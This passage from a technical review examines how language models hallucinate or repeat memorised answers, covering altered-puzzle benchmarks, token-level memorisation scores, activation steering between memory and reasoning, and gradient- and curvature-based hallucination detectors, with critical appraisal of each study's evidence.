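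Phi-2 also gave heights for Mount Cook and for Mount Silverhorn, which doesn't exist. It was almost equally uncertain about both, with an entropy (a measure of how widely the probability is spread) of 2.14 for Mount Cook and 2.36 for Mount Silverhorn. But the activations for Mount Cook pointed to words such as "volcano" and "climbers", while those for Mount Silverhorn pointed only to plausible numbers, such as 1,100 and 1,200. For Mount Silverhorn, the model produced the right kind of answer, a mountain's height, with no apparent information about the mountain itself. Tuomi doesn't present this as an error detector, and chose the published cases as the clearest of several hundred readings. The activations can also contain a fact that doesn't appear in the words this method finds.

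Cheang and colleagues came closest to a proper test by separating errors that draw on associations with the subject from errors that don't. LLaMA-3-8B's activations at the end of the prompt were similar across errors of the second kind. At layer 25, their average similarity was about 0.5 (1 means they point in the same direction), compared with about 0.2 for correct answers. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the questions' shared wording, because little information about the subject has reached that position. Such activations come close to encoding the answer's category without the specific fact, which explains why the study's probes detected these errors so well.

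The same probes did poorly on errors that use a real association, such as Chicago for Barack Obama's birthplace. "Japanese" is a similar case because its association with Honda specifically supports that answer, so a detector that looks for missing support could easily overlook the error. Adding association-based errors to the training data also lowered the probes' AUROC from about 0.9 to about 0.8 on errors that don't depend on the subject. Cheang and colleagues measured how much each answer depended on the subject, but they used this to sort the errors and didn't test it as a detector.

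A wrong answer from the right category doesn't always mean the model lacks the fact. Ruscio and Thompson found correct answers in the middle layers even when they required the correct answer to score higher than other answers to the same type of question. Knowledge of the category alone wouldn't be enough to meet that requirement. They suggest that a common word of the right type can start with an advantage in the final scores, and that the correct answer needs enough specific support to overcome it.

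*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the term "semantic illusion" for errors a model makes even though it can answer an equivalent question correctly. The 11.5% of Llama-3's answers that went from right to wrong fit this description. One way to check for such errors is to ask again without the irrelevant sentence and flag any answer that changes. Judging by the published rates, this would flag 54% of Llama-3's wrong answers and 17% of its right ones, for an AUROC of about 0.69. It would miss every error the model makes both times, and the user would need to know which sentence to remove.

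## Familiar problems altered, and unusual scenarios

In a well-known riddle, a man stands on one side of a river and his dog on the other. The man calls the dog, which crosses without getting wet or using a bridge. The solution is that the river is frozen. But if someone sets the riddle on a hot day, that answer must be wrong.

The answer to the original riddle reveals little about how a model found it, because a model that memorised the solution and one that worked it out by a general method will both answer that the river is frozen. If the riddle is set on a hot day, the river can't be frozen, and the memorised solution fails. Solving this version is therefore better evidence of a general method. Failure is more ambiguous, because the model may have considered the weather and still not found a solution.

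### Altered puzzles and reworded questions

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) collected 25 classic puzzles and wrote 149 altered versions with different answers. In their version of the riddle, it is hot and raining heavily, and the dog crosses the river without wetting any of its fur. One form of the question is whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald.

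The leading models of late 2024 and early 2025 solved nearly all the original puzzles but did much worse on the altered ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 59.7% of the altered puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, solved 29.5%. o3 solved 48 altered puzzles that GPT-4o didn't, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 didn't. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues attribute most errors to models repeating the original solution or overcomplicating the problem. However, some of the altered puzzles are new trick questions, so a model could fail them without having memorised anything.

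Another test changes the wording but keeps the answer the same. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions in two ways. One version used different words, and the other also replaced names with descriptions, such as "the city with the Eiffel Tower" for Paris. Across six models, average accuracy was 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on the reworded ones and 54.5% on the ones with descriptions. In law, accuracy fell from 63.5% to 43.7% when descriptions replaced names, but in history it fell only from 82.3% to 80.2%.

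These drops are weak evidence of memorisation. A description makes a question harder because the model first has to work out what the description refers to. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 58.8% to 67.7% on the reworded questions, perhaps because it had written them. The paper's averages are also inconsistent, implying a drop of 7.0 percentage points when calculated by model but 11.5 when calculated by subject, although both cover the same questions.

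Another experiment gives clearer signs that the models had seen the test before. Reddy M and Karmakar hid one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asked the model to restore it. On average, the models reproduced 14.2% of these options word for word, which would be hard to do without having seen them. The paper's headline figure, that models had memorised 72.5% of the questions, is much less convincing because it includes every question in which a model could supply a single missing word, and the rest of the sentence often makes that word easy to guess.

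### Common phrases in written reasoning

Memorised patterns can also affect individual steps when a model writes out its reasoning. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, developed a method called STIM to measure this. For each token, it compares the model's 20 most probable choices with how often each one appears in similar contexts in the training text. It does this for three kinds of context:

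- *Local* context is the run of words just before the token. STIM finds the longest run that appears in the training text followed by the chosen token, then counts how often each of the 20 candidates follows it.
- *Mid-range* context is the part of the answer that the model has already written. STIM picks out the five tokens there that most influenced the choice, and counts how often each candidate appears alongside them.
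- *Long-range* context is the question. STIM again uses the five most influential tokens.

Each score is the rank correlation between the candidates' probabilities and their counts. If there were only four candidates, and the model ranked them by frequency but swapped the last two, the correlation would be 0.8.

In one example, a model had to count how many times "pitanga", a fruit, appeared in a list. It wrongly wrote that the word was "appearing 5 times". The token "5" had a local score of 0.81, a mid-range score of 0.24 and a long-range score of 0.03. The model seems to have followed a common phrase instead of counting.

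Li, Chen and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on four tasks, each in a usual form and a less familiar, "long-tail" form. The word problems and formulas came from GSM8K. The last column of the table shows how often a wrong token's local score was the highest of its three scores.

| Task | Less familiar version | Accuracy, usual → unusual | Wrong tokens with mainly local links, usual → unusual |
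|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | Larger numbers, decimals or binary | 82.0% → 25.6% | 67.3% → 47.4% |
| Formulas | Larger numbers, decimals or binary | 89.8% → 39.3% | 51.7% → 44.3% |
| Counting fruit | Rarer fruit or longer lists | 43.1% → 19.2% | 52.0% → 66.3% |
| Capitalising titles | Capitalise only the last word | 26.7% → 53.1% | 64.7% → 64.9% |

The model capitalised 87.5% of ordinary titles correctly when it answered directly, probably because it had memorised many of them, but only 26.7% when it wrote out the steps.

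To study the errors, the researchers took 200 right and 200 wrong answers for each task and version. A separate model found the first faulty step in each wrong answer, and GPT-4o marked the tokens responsible. For comparison, they used the most doubtful step in each right answer. They took the highest of each token's three scores as its overall degree of memorisation.

These scores were higher for word problems and formulas, which require several connected steps, than for counting and capitalising. They were also higher for the unusual version of every task except counting. In a smaller OLMo 2 model, the average score was also higher for the unusual version of both tasks tested. It rose from 0.43 to 0.48 for word problems and from 0.35 to 0.42 for titles.

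As the numbers and instructions became less familiar, the model's choices followed the frequencies in its training text more closely. The model could add and multiply to some extent, but unfamiliar problems didn't make it rely on that ability alone. These results contradict the simple view that a model turns to a broader pattern when a question is sparsely covered and it has no stored answer.

The unusual versions were harder as well as less familiar, so difficulty may explain part of the increase. A high score also doesn't mean that the model used a narrow memory. The tendency to write "5" after "appearing" could affect many different texts, so it is broad in that sense, even though it isn't a correct way to count fruit.

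The 67% figure for local memorisation doesn't show that local memorisation caused two-thirds of the errors, because one of the three scores will always be the largest, even if all are low. It is also the highest of the eight figures in the table, and the smaller model's highest was 57%. A wrong digit could also come from the model's faulty rules for arithmetic.

Still, the scores help to locate errors. Within a faulty step, the token with the highest score was wrong about 30% of the time, compared with about 14% for a token picked at random. At least one of the top three was wrong 56.6% of the time, compared with 38.4% for random picks. The top-three results were better for word problems (67.0%) and formulas (68.0%) than for counting and capitalising.

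This test starts with a step already known to be wrong. Finding the faulty step would be harder, because the meaning of a high score depends on how familiar the problem is. In the smaller model, right answers had higher average scores than wrong ones on the usual tasks (0.39 versus 0.36) but lower scores on the unusual ones (0.44 versus 0.47). A detector that flagged high scores as errors would therefore do worse than chance on familiar problems and only slightly better than chance on unfamiliar ones.

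### Switching between memory and reasoning

STIM needs access to the training text, but a model's activations might show directly whether it is remembering or reasoning. Fu, Tu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Think or Remember?* by training two small GPT-2 models so that each could do both on almost identical prompts.

One model read short descriptions such as "Rose is eagle. Rose is crimson. Vicky is eagle" and had to give Vicky's colour. The correct inference is crimson, because Vicky and Rose are both eagles. But in training, each name had always appeared with the same colour, such as red for Vicky. The answer therefore showed whether the model had used its memory ("red") or the text ("crimson").

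The other model added four numbers. The researchers had trained it to produce a random string whenever the third and fourth numbers were one of ten particular pairs. If it gave the correct total instead, it had applied what it had learned about addition.

The researchers then changed each prompt slightly by reordering the sentences or swapping the first two numbers. This changed the model's behaviour in about 11% of the colour questions and 8.5% of the sums. They compared these pairs of prompts and found neurons whose activations differed between memory and reasoning. The differences were small in the early layers and grew in later ones, where classifiers could also predict the behaviour more accurately.

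Fu and colleagues tested whether the neurons mattered by shifting the activations of the most relevant 10%. As a control, they applied the same shifts to random neurons.

| Change in behaviour | Relevant neurons shifted | Random neurons shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Colours: memory to reasoning | 83.7% | 8.4% |
| Colours: reasoning to memory | 35.8% | 2.3% |
| Sums: memory to reasoning | 70.3% | 6.3% |
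| Sums: reasoning to memory | 67.6% | 0% |

Steering towards memory worked less well for the colours, and 30.4% of the answers in that test were neither the memorised colour nor the correct one. For the sums, some of the neurons may control only the form of the output, because a memorised string looks nothing like a calculation. The colour questions avoid this problem, since both kinds of answer are colours. Both models were small and specially trained to have two competing behaviours, so a large model might not separate the behaviours as clearly.

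Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a similar distinction in ordinary models with seven to nine billion parameters. They calculated a direction from the activations h at the end of each question:

r = (average h for reasoning questions) − (average h for memory questions)

GPT-4o scored each MMLU-Pro question from 0 to 1 for how much reasoning it required. The researchers also treated all of GSM8K as reasoning and all of PopQA, a collection of factual questions, as memory. In all four model families they studied, the direction separated reasoning questions from memory questions. How far a question's activations lay along the direction also correlated with GPT-4o's scores, with a rank correlation of 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for Mistral 7B. Programming tasks, which require both recall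 and reasoning, fell near the middle.

Steering along this direction improved accuracy much more in some models than in others. On the MMLU-Pro reasoning questions, Gemma 2 9B rose from 29.2% to 44.7%, but Mistral 7B rose only from 20.8% to 21.7%. Steering the opposite way helped with memory questions. For example, Llama 3 8B had answered that a sound wave with four times the frequency would travel at a quarter of the speed. After being steered towards memory, it correctly answered that the speed stays the same.

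### The type of question or the way of answering

GPT-4o's labels describe what a question seems to require, not what the model did to answer it, so the direction might just separate mathematics questions from general knowledge questions.

Nabi provides evidence for this concern. On the 400 examples that a single direction separated perfectly, a classifier that used only the words in the question reached an AUROC of 0.99. The two groups had similar lengths, and length alone gave only 0.66. A detector could therefore separate the groups by recognising words such as "total" and "each", without any information about how the model will answer.

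Hong and colleagues argue that the direction reflects more than vocabulary, because it works across subjects and in both English and Chinese. Their best evidence comes from GSM-Symbolic, which has 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with details such as the numbers changed. Suppressing the reasoning direction reduced accuracy more on these altered problems than on the originals. Both sets contain the same type of question, so question type alone can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the models had seen some of the original problems in training and could partly answer them from memory.

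A mismatch between the question and the model's state might also signal an error. Hong and colleagues selected 184 questions that Llama 3 8B had answered wrongly and for which its activations were on the opposite side from GPT-4o's label. Shifting the activations to the expected side corrected 21% of the answers, but accuracy could only go up because all the original answers were wrong. Testing whether a mismatch helps detect errors would also require counting how often it occurs with right answers.

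Fu and colleagues' design comes closer to measuring how the model answers, because it compares two responses to nearly the same prompt. A similar test for larger models could pair original problems with altered ones and check whether the activations differ when the model repeats the old solution.

### Walking to the car wash

Newer models have also failed at unusual everyday problems. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which a user of the social network Mastodon told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away. He asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

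Even a model that recommends driving may not have thought about where the car needs to be. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that it might simply prefer driving. To investigate, they varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in seven open models and measured

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

They compared the results with those for a trip to a coffee shop, which doesn't require a car. If a model understood that the car had to be at the car wash, s would be negative at every distance. Instead, the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way on both trips. The need for a car lowered s by a roughly constant amount, which in six models was too small to outweigh the effect of a short distance.

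GPT-OSS-120B correctly recommended driving, but it followed the same pattern. It preferred walking only weakly, with s at 0.9 even for coffee 10 metres away. Needing a car lowered s by about 2.5 on average, which was enough to change the answer.

To test other models, Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differed by a small edit. In one pair, replacing a couch with a lamp makes the object light enough to carry. The table shows how often models chose the option that the hidden requirement calls for, such as driving to the car wash. A perfect score would be 100% when the requirement applies and 0% when it doesn't.

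| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it often acted as if one applied when it didn't. It would have ranked first of the ten models on the unusual scenarios alone, but it ranked fourth on the paired test. The comparison with people is slightly unfair to the models, because the researchers kept only scenarios where most people agreed.

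Current models do much worse on problems designed to mislead them. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that were impossible to carry out, such as using a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water, and that included irrelevant numbers inviting a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the request was impossible and declined to go along with it in 54.8% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 45.5% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 14.4%. Models often noticed the impossibility but helped anyway, which counted as a failure. GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0% of cases.

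The low scores don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use, because the researchers rewrote and selected the requests to make a strong model fail. But Wu, Xue and colleagues also found that models could often state the relevant fact when asked about it without the misleading task, so in those cases the models had failed to use information they had learned.

Models can abandon a usual answer when the problem clearly rules it out. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave four open models logic puzzles with several correct solutions. Each model kept returning to one solution, and different models often preferred the same one. But when extra clues left only a rarely chosen solution, the models usually found it. Their preferences also changed with the order in which the puzzle listed the possible values. This suggests that the usual answer came from the order in which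 the models searched, so a repeated answer isn't always a sign of memorisation.

### Known facts and wrong answers

Models can also fail to use facts they have learned about people. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, then added a fact that ruled one out. The model had to name the other. The researchers also asked about the relevant facts separately, to check whether the model had learned them.

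Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 23.9% of the 2,925 questions wrong when set to think only briefly. In 61% of those errors, it had answered both separate questions correctly. More thinking reduced its error rate to 6.2%, and DeepSeek V3.2's from 37.2% to 10.6%. The extra thinking made little difference to GPT-5.2, whose rate went from 11.8% to 10.3%, or to Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose rate went from 2.5% to 3.1%. Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rate may not be comparable.

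Hu and colleagues suggest that a common association from training can outweigh the deciding fact. A model might choose Albert Einstein for a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity, because the two so often appear together. In their theory, the ratio of the two answers' probabilities depends on how often the training data contained each association:

P(wrong answer) / P(right answer) ≳ π(common association) / π(correct association)

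Here π is the relative frequency in training. The derivation assumes that, once a question has named the two candidates, the rest of it doesn't change their relative weight. That comes close to assuming the error, since the deciding fact is in the rest of the question. The researchers didn't measure the frequencies, but they did measure fame, using data such as Wikipedia page views, and found that models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was more famous. So if frequency is responsible, it must be the frequency of particular associations, not of names.

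These errors are hard to detect from inside a model. Three detectors based on activations reached an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.66 on answers by Llama 3.1 8B. Semantic entropy reached 0.53, because the model was often confidently wrong. A program that compared the answer with both scientists' full profiles reached 0.99, but it needed a reliable source for the facts.

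## Detecting confident errors by how sharp the loss is

Asking a question again exposed DeepSeek-V3's birthday guesses, because the dates differed. Semantic entropy turns such disagreement into a number. Researchers group the sampled answers by meaning and calculate

semantic entropy = −Σ p(meaning) × ln p(meaning)

If ten answers divide into groups of five, three and two, the entropy is about 1.03. If all ten agree, the entropy is zero, whether the shared answer is correct (Barack Obama was born in Honolulu) or wrong (he was born in Chicago).

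In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) designed their method to catch wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one. The method was not meant to catch errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data repeated a misconception.

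### Where confident errors come from

Consistent errors are much more common in chat models than in base models. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and their chat versions 22,267 factual questions. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. Each base model made 38 to 104 confident errors, while each chat version made 560 to 2,061. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each question behind the chat models' confident errors, the same wrong name recurred for 68.4% of the errors. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in chat models.

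Huang and colleagues attribute much of this overconfidence to preference training, which trains the model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable than the other. The loss keeps falling as the gap in probability widens, even on subjects the model has learned little about. A model can therefore become confident in a wrong answer without having memorized it.

Some confident errors concern facts the model has stored. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) chose questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then put them in a new setting, such as a child asking for help with a school project. Between 10% and 40% of the model's errors there were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. This held whether they measured certainty by the first token's probability, by its lead over the runner-up or by semantic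 entropy. The threshold could be as low as a probability of 0.5, so many of these errors were less confident than the ones Huang and colleagues counted. In the chat version of Mistral 7B, though, about a fifth had a probability of 0.9 or more.

### Flat facts and sharp errors

To catch such errors, a detector has to measure something other than doubt. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, propose measuring the curvature of the loss. They suggest that a model learns a well-supported fact from many different contexts, so many weights contribute to it and the loss would stay flat when they change slightly. A confident error, which they call a "stubborn hallucination", would come from a few unusual or noisy examples and depend on a precise setting of the weights, so the loss would rise sharply when they change slightly. If they are right, breadth separates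 true answers from false ones even when the model is equally confident in both.

Computing the curvature for every answer would take too long, so their method estimates it indirectly:

1. Ask the model a question, such as who directed *Inception*, and take its most probable answer.
2. Use a separate program to find the main name in the answer, here Christopher Nolan. Only the tokens of the name count towards the loss, because predictable words such as "was directed by" would dilute the signal.
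3. Treat the answer as if it were correct, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights in the model's last layer.
4. Add random noise to the question's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens as they enter the model. Then compute the gradient for the same answer again.
5. Compare the two gradients.

The score combines the size of the first gradient with the change in direction:

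score = ‖g_clean‖ × (1 − cos(g_clean, g_noisy))

Here ‖g_clean‖ is the norm (length) of the gradient without noise. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. An answer with a norm of 0.2 and a cosine of 0.98 scores 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, which suggests a fact. An answer with a norm of 1.5 and a cosine of 0.6 scores 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, which is 150 times as high and suggests an error.

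The noise is added to the question, but the curvature is measured with respect to the weights. Liew and colleagues connect the two by noting that a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W. If noise changes the input by Δh, the output changes by WΔh. Changing the weights by WΔh hᵀ/‖h‖² and leaving the input alone has the same effect on that output. A small change to the question is therefore roughly equivalent to a small change to the weights.

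### How well the score detects errors

Liew and colleagues first tested the score on all of a model's answers. They then sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions where all five closely agreed in meaning. The table compares the score's AUROC with that of the best of six rival methods, which include semantic entropy, the model's own judgement of its answer and two measures of its activations.

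| Model and questions | All answers: score | All answers: best rival | Consistent answers: score | Consistent answers: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.763 | 0.731 | 0.698 | 0.687 |
| Llama-2 7B, SQuAD | 0.692 | 0.682 | 0.737 | 0.622 |
| Llama-2 7B, Natural Questions | 0.695 | 0.690 | 0.702 | 0.675 |
| Llama-3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.813 | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.695 |
| Llama-3 8B, SQuAD | 0.774 | 0.678 | 0.782 | 0.664 |
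| Llama-3 8B, Natural Questions | 0.771 | 0.697 | 0.766 | 0.761 |

The score came first every time, but its lead on consistent answers was large only for SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. On TriviaQA, the lead was 0.011 for Llama-2 and 0.024 for Llama-3. On all answers, the score also came first with Mistral 7B and on simple arithmetic word problems, where its AUROC ranged from 0.895 to 0.973.

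For Llama-3 on Natural Questions, the best competing method was a version of semantic entropy that only counts how many answers share each meaning. It scored 0.761, but would have scored 0.5 if the model had given the same answer every time. The "consistent" answers evidently still included some disagreement, so they aren't all confident errors.

The results also depend on how the researchers decided which answers were right. The table uses labels from BERTScore, which measures how close the model's answer is in meaning to the reference answer. When Liew and colleagues instead labelled the full set of answers by shared words, another score beat theirs in 6 of 12 comparisons, including SQuAD with all three models. They rightly argue that word overlap penalises correct paraphrases. But for consistent answers they report only results with BERTScore labels, so their score's large lead on SQuAD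 may be partly due to that choice.

### Curvature or confidence?

Liew and colleagues also directly measured the curvature in the sharpest direction for 50 correct and 50 wrong answers by Llama-3 8B to TriviaQA questions. All the answers were consistent and had a probability above 80%. The curvature had a correlation of 0.855 with their score, and was on average 2.5 times as high for the wrong answers as for the correct ones.

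So the score tracks curvature, at least in this sample, but both might reflect confidence. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and gives its choice a probability p, so that the loss is −ln p. With respect to the gap between the two tokens' scores, the loss has a slope of size 1 − p and a curvature of p(1 − p). At a probability of 99%, the slope is 0.01 and the curvature 0.0099. At 97.5%, they are 0.025 and 0.024. An error given a probability of 97.5% would therefore have about 2.5 times the gradient and curvature of a fact given 99%, even if the model had stored both in the same way. Comparing facts and errors with equal probabilities would rule out this explanation, but Liew and colleagues required only that the probability exceed 80%.

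Even small differences in confidence help identify errors. Huang and colleagues selected chat models' answers with an average probability of at least 0.95, half of them wrong. Asking the model again barely helped find the errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral 7B and 0.52 for Qwen 8B. The average probability did better, at 0.66 and 0.72, and the entropy of the final probabilities reached 0.69 and 0.73. These figures aren't far below the 0.70–0.78 that Liew and colleagues report for consistent answers, though the models and questions differ.

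One of Liew and colleagues' own tests suggests that confidence isn't the whole explanation. They took the gradient from the weights that produce the final token scores, where confidence should affect it most directly. With Llama-2, the AUROC was only 0.49–0.64 across the four sets of questions, compared with 0.69–0.89 for the last layer. The last layer's gradient therefore seems to contain information beyond confidence, although it isn't clear that this is curvature.

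The mathematical argument doesn't settle this either. It assumes that the gradient is zero before the researchers add noise, and concludes that

‖g_noisy‖ ≲ (highest curvature) × (size of the equivalent change in the weights)

But the gradient without noise is a factor in the score, so if the assumption held, every answer would score zero. It usually doesn't hold, because training minimises the average loss over all the data and leaves a nonzero gradient for most individual answers. The inequality also gives only an upper limit, so high curvature allows a large gradient but doesn't guarantee one.

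Another difficulty is that the argument applies to small disturbances, but at the standard setting the noise is about 8 times as large as the question's embeddings in Llama-2, 14 times in Llama-3 and 47 times in Mistral. Noise that large must obscure most of the question. Yet with Llama-3, changing the noise level by a factor of 1,000 moved the AUROC by less than 0.03. Llama-2 varied more than the paper's description of a fluctuation below 2% suggests. Its AUROC on SQuAD ranged from 0.69 to 0.80, without steadily rising or falling as the noise increased.

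Liew and colleagues take this stability as evidence that the sharpness around an error extends over a wide region, but it may have a simpler explanation. If strong noise makes the second gradient nearly perpendicular to the first, the cosine is close to zero for every answer and the score is close to ‖g_clean‖, which doesn't depend on the noise. Replacing the noise with a blank prompt (a single space) worked about as well for Llama-3 on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.815 compared with 0.813 for noise. Liew and colleagues don't report separate results for the norm and the cosine, so it's unclear how much each contributes.

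### The same function with a different curvature

Curvature also depends on how a network represents what it has learned, an objection that Dinh and colleagues raised in 2017 and Liew and colleagues discuss. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and should output the input unchanged. The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 both do this perfectly. With the loss ½(ab − 1)², the highest curvature at a perfect setting is a² + b², which is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second, even though both networks always give the same answers.

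Liew and colleagues reply that they compare answers within one trained model, whose weights stay fixed. This makes the comparison well defined, and it may well work in practice, since training tends to produce weights of fairly ordinary sizes. But it doesn't fully answer the objection. If two answers depend on different pairs of weights, rescaling one pair can make its answer look sharper than the other without changing either answer, so their ranking by curvature can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

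### Rare facts that are true

The most serious problem for the method, which Liew and colleagues acknowledge, is that the loss may be as sharp around a rare fact as around a confident error. Feldman argued that a model often has to memorise rare facts. If a model has learned the provincial surveyor's birthday from the only web page that gives it, a sharpness detector may well reject the correct date.

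A high AUROC can hide this problem. Suppose a model gives 1,000 confident answers. Of the 800 about well-known subjects, 760 are right and 40 are wrong. Of the 200 about obscure subjects, 120 are right and 80 are wrong. A detector that flags only the 200 answers about obscure subjects catches 80 of the 120 errors, but also flags 120 of the 880 correct answers. Its AUROC is 0.77, about as good as the best results in the table for consistent answers. Within either group, however, its AUROC is 0.5, because it only separates obscure subjects from well-known ones.

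Liew and colleagues don't report separate results for rare and common facts, so their experiments can't rule this out. Such a detector would still have some use. If users ignored the answers it flagged, 95% of the remaining answers would be correct, compared with 88% of all answers. However, 60% of the warnings would be false alarms, and the detector wouldn't help users decide which obscure answers to trust.

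Liew and colleagues argue that this caution is desirable when the stakes are high, because a memory that depends on a precise setting of the weights is less reliable than a well-supported one. In the example, the detector rejects three correct answers for every two errors it catches, so it is worth using if an undetected error is more than 1.5 times as bad as a lost correct answer. A doctor checking a dose would probably accept that, especially with a reference book at hand. For someone researching provincial surveyors, nearly every answer would carry a warning. People also need a model's help more with obscure facts, since they can easily check the capital of France elsewhere.

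### Narrow storage and flat facts

Goodfire's finding that factual recall depends partly on flat directions does not necessarily support the hypothesis, because its K-FAC estimates are averages, and a direction that is flat on average can be sharp for the one fact that depends on it. If models store facts in narrowly shared directions, a method that measures one answer at a time should find those directions sharp, the opposite of what Liew and colleagues propose.

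The two results are compatible if coverage determines how a model stores a fact. Goodfire's edit damaged recall of rare relations far more than recall of common ones. Common facts may rely on widely shared directions and look flat by either measure, while rare facts may rely on narrow directions. The hypothesis requires only that facts be flatter than confident errors, not that they be as flat as grammar or logic. It could therefore hold for most trivia questions but fail for rare facts such as birthdays.

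Some evidence doesn't fit even this version. Eichin and colleagues found that changing a model's weights affected its loss most on passages that had appeared often in training, although they studied recitation, not facts. Confident errors can also come from broad patterns. The training data contains plenty of support for the link between Obama and Chicago, and for any popular misconception. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around misconceptions, Liew and colleagues' score still reached an AUROC of 0.66–0.70. With Llama-3 and Mistral, though, this was only about 0.01 better than asking the model to judge its own answer.

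Preference training complicates this further because it can make a model confident in a guess it never memorised. Liew and colleagues' main models appear from their names to be base versions, whereas most of the confident errors Huang and colleagues found were in chat models.

### Other ways to use gradients

Two other methods from 2026 look for errors in gradients without trying to estimate curvature. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, ask how much an answer's probability would vary if training had produced slightly different weights. For small variations,

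variance of p ≈ gᵀ Σ g

where g is the gradient of the probability and Σ describes how uncertain each weight is and how the weights vary together. Estimating Σ properly requires the training data, which is rarely available. They therefore treat all the weights as equally and independently uncertain, which reduces the formula to the squared norm of the gradient, ‖g‖², up to a constant. They also use p(1 − p) to measure the uncertainty in the output itself.

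Averaged over four models, the squared norm had an AUROC of 0.52 on TriviaQA, barely better than chance (0.5), while asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.69. On TruthfulQA, the squared norm scored 0.55 alone and 0.63 when combined with p(1 − p), compared with 0.54 for semantic entropy and 0.55 for asking the model. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that the method works best when a model has learned conflicting answers, such as a popular myth and the truth. In factual recall, a model can settle on a wrong answer as firmly as on a right one.

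This result conflicts with Liew and colleagues' 0.76–0.83 on TriviaQA, but the two norms measure different things. Grünefeld and colleagues use the gradient of the probability. In the two-token example, its size is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for an answer at either 10% or 90%, so their norm can be the same for a very doubtful answer and a fairly confident one. Liew and colleagues use the gradient of the loss, whose size is 1 − p. This is 0.9 for the answer at 10% and 0.1 for the one at 90%, so their norm separates the two. Liew and colleagues also use the whole answer, not just the name.

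The squared norm doesn't transfer well between models either. When Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier on three models and tested it on the fourth, its AUROC was between 0.37 and 0.55, and larger gradients were sometimes associated with right answers instead of wrong ones. Adjusting for the overall size of the weights didn't help. A cut-off chosen for one model could therefore mislead when used on another.

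*Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026), by contrast, learns from labelled examples which gradients accompany errors. It follows each question with a fixed reply, such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately", and computes the gradient of the loss on that reply in every layer. It averages these gradients separately over questions the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined to answer. For a new question, it measures how closely the gradient's direction in each layer matches these averages, and a small transformer uses the results to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

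| Method | Gradient of | What it measures | AUROC on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liew and colleagues | The loss on the name in the answer | Size, and change of direction under noise | 0.76–0.83 |
| Grünefeld and colleagues | The average probability of the answer's tokens | Squared size | 0.52 on average |
| Kamat and colleagues | The loss on a fixed reply | Similarity in direction to labelled examples | 0.81–0.86 |

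The figures come from different models and different ways of marking answers, so we can't use them to rank the methods precisely. On the same models and questions as *Grad Detect*, semantic entropy reached 0.74–0.81, and a probe trained on the last layer's activations reached 0.69–0.77. *Grad Detect* compares only the directions of gradients, so its success can't come from their size. This makes it better evidence than Liew and colleagues' score that gradients contain information beyond the model's confidence.

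But *Grad Detect* computes its score from the question and a fixed reply, so the score is the same whether the model answers Honolulu in one attempt or Chicago in another. It estimates whether the model tends to get this sort of question right, which is closer to recognising an unfamiliar name than to checking a fact.

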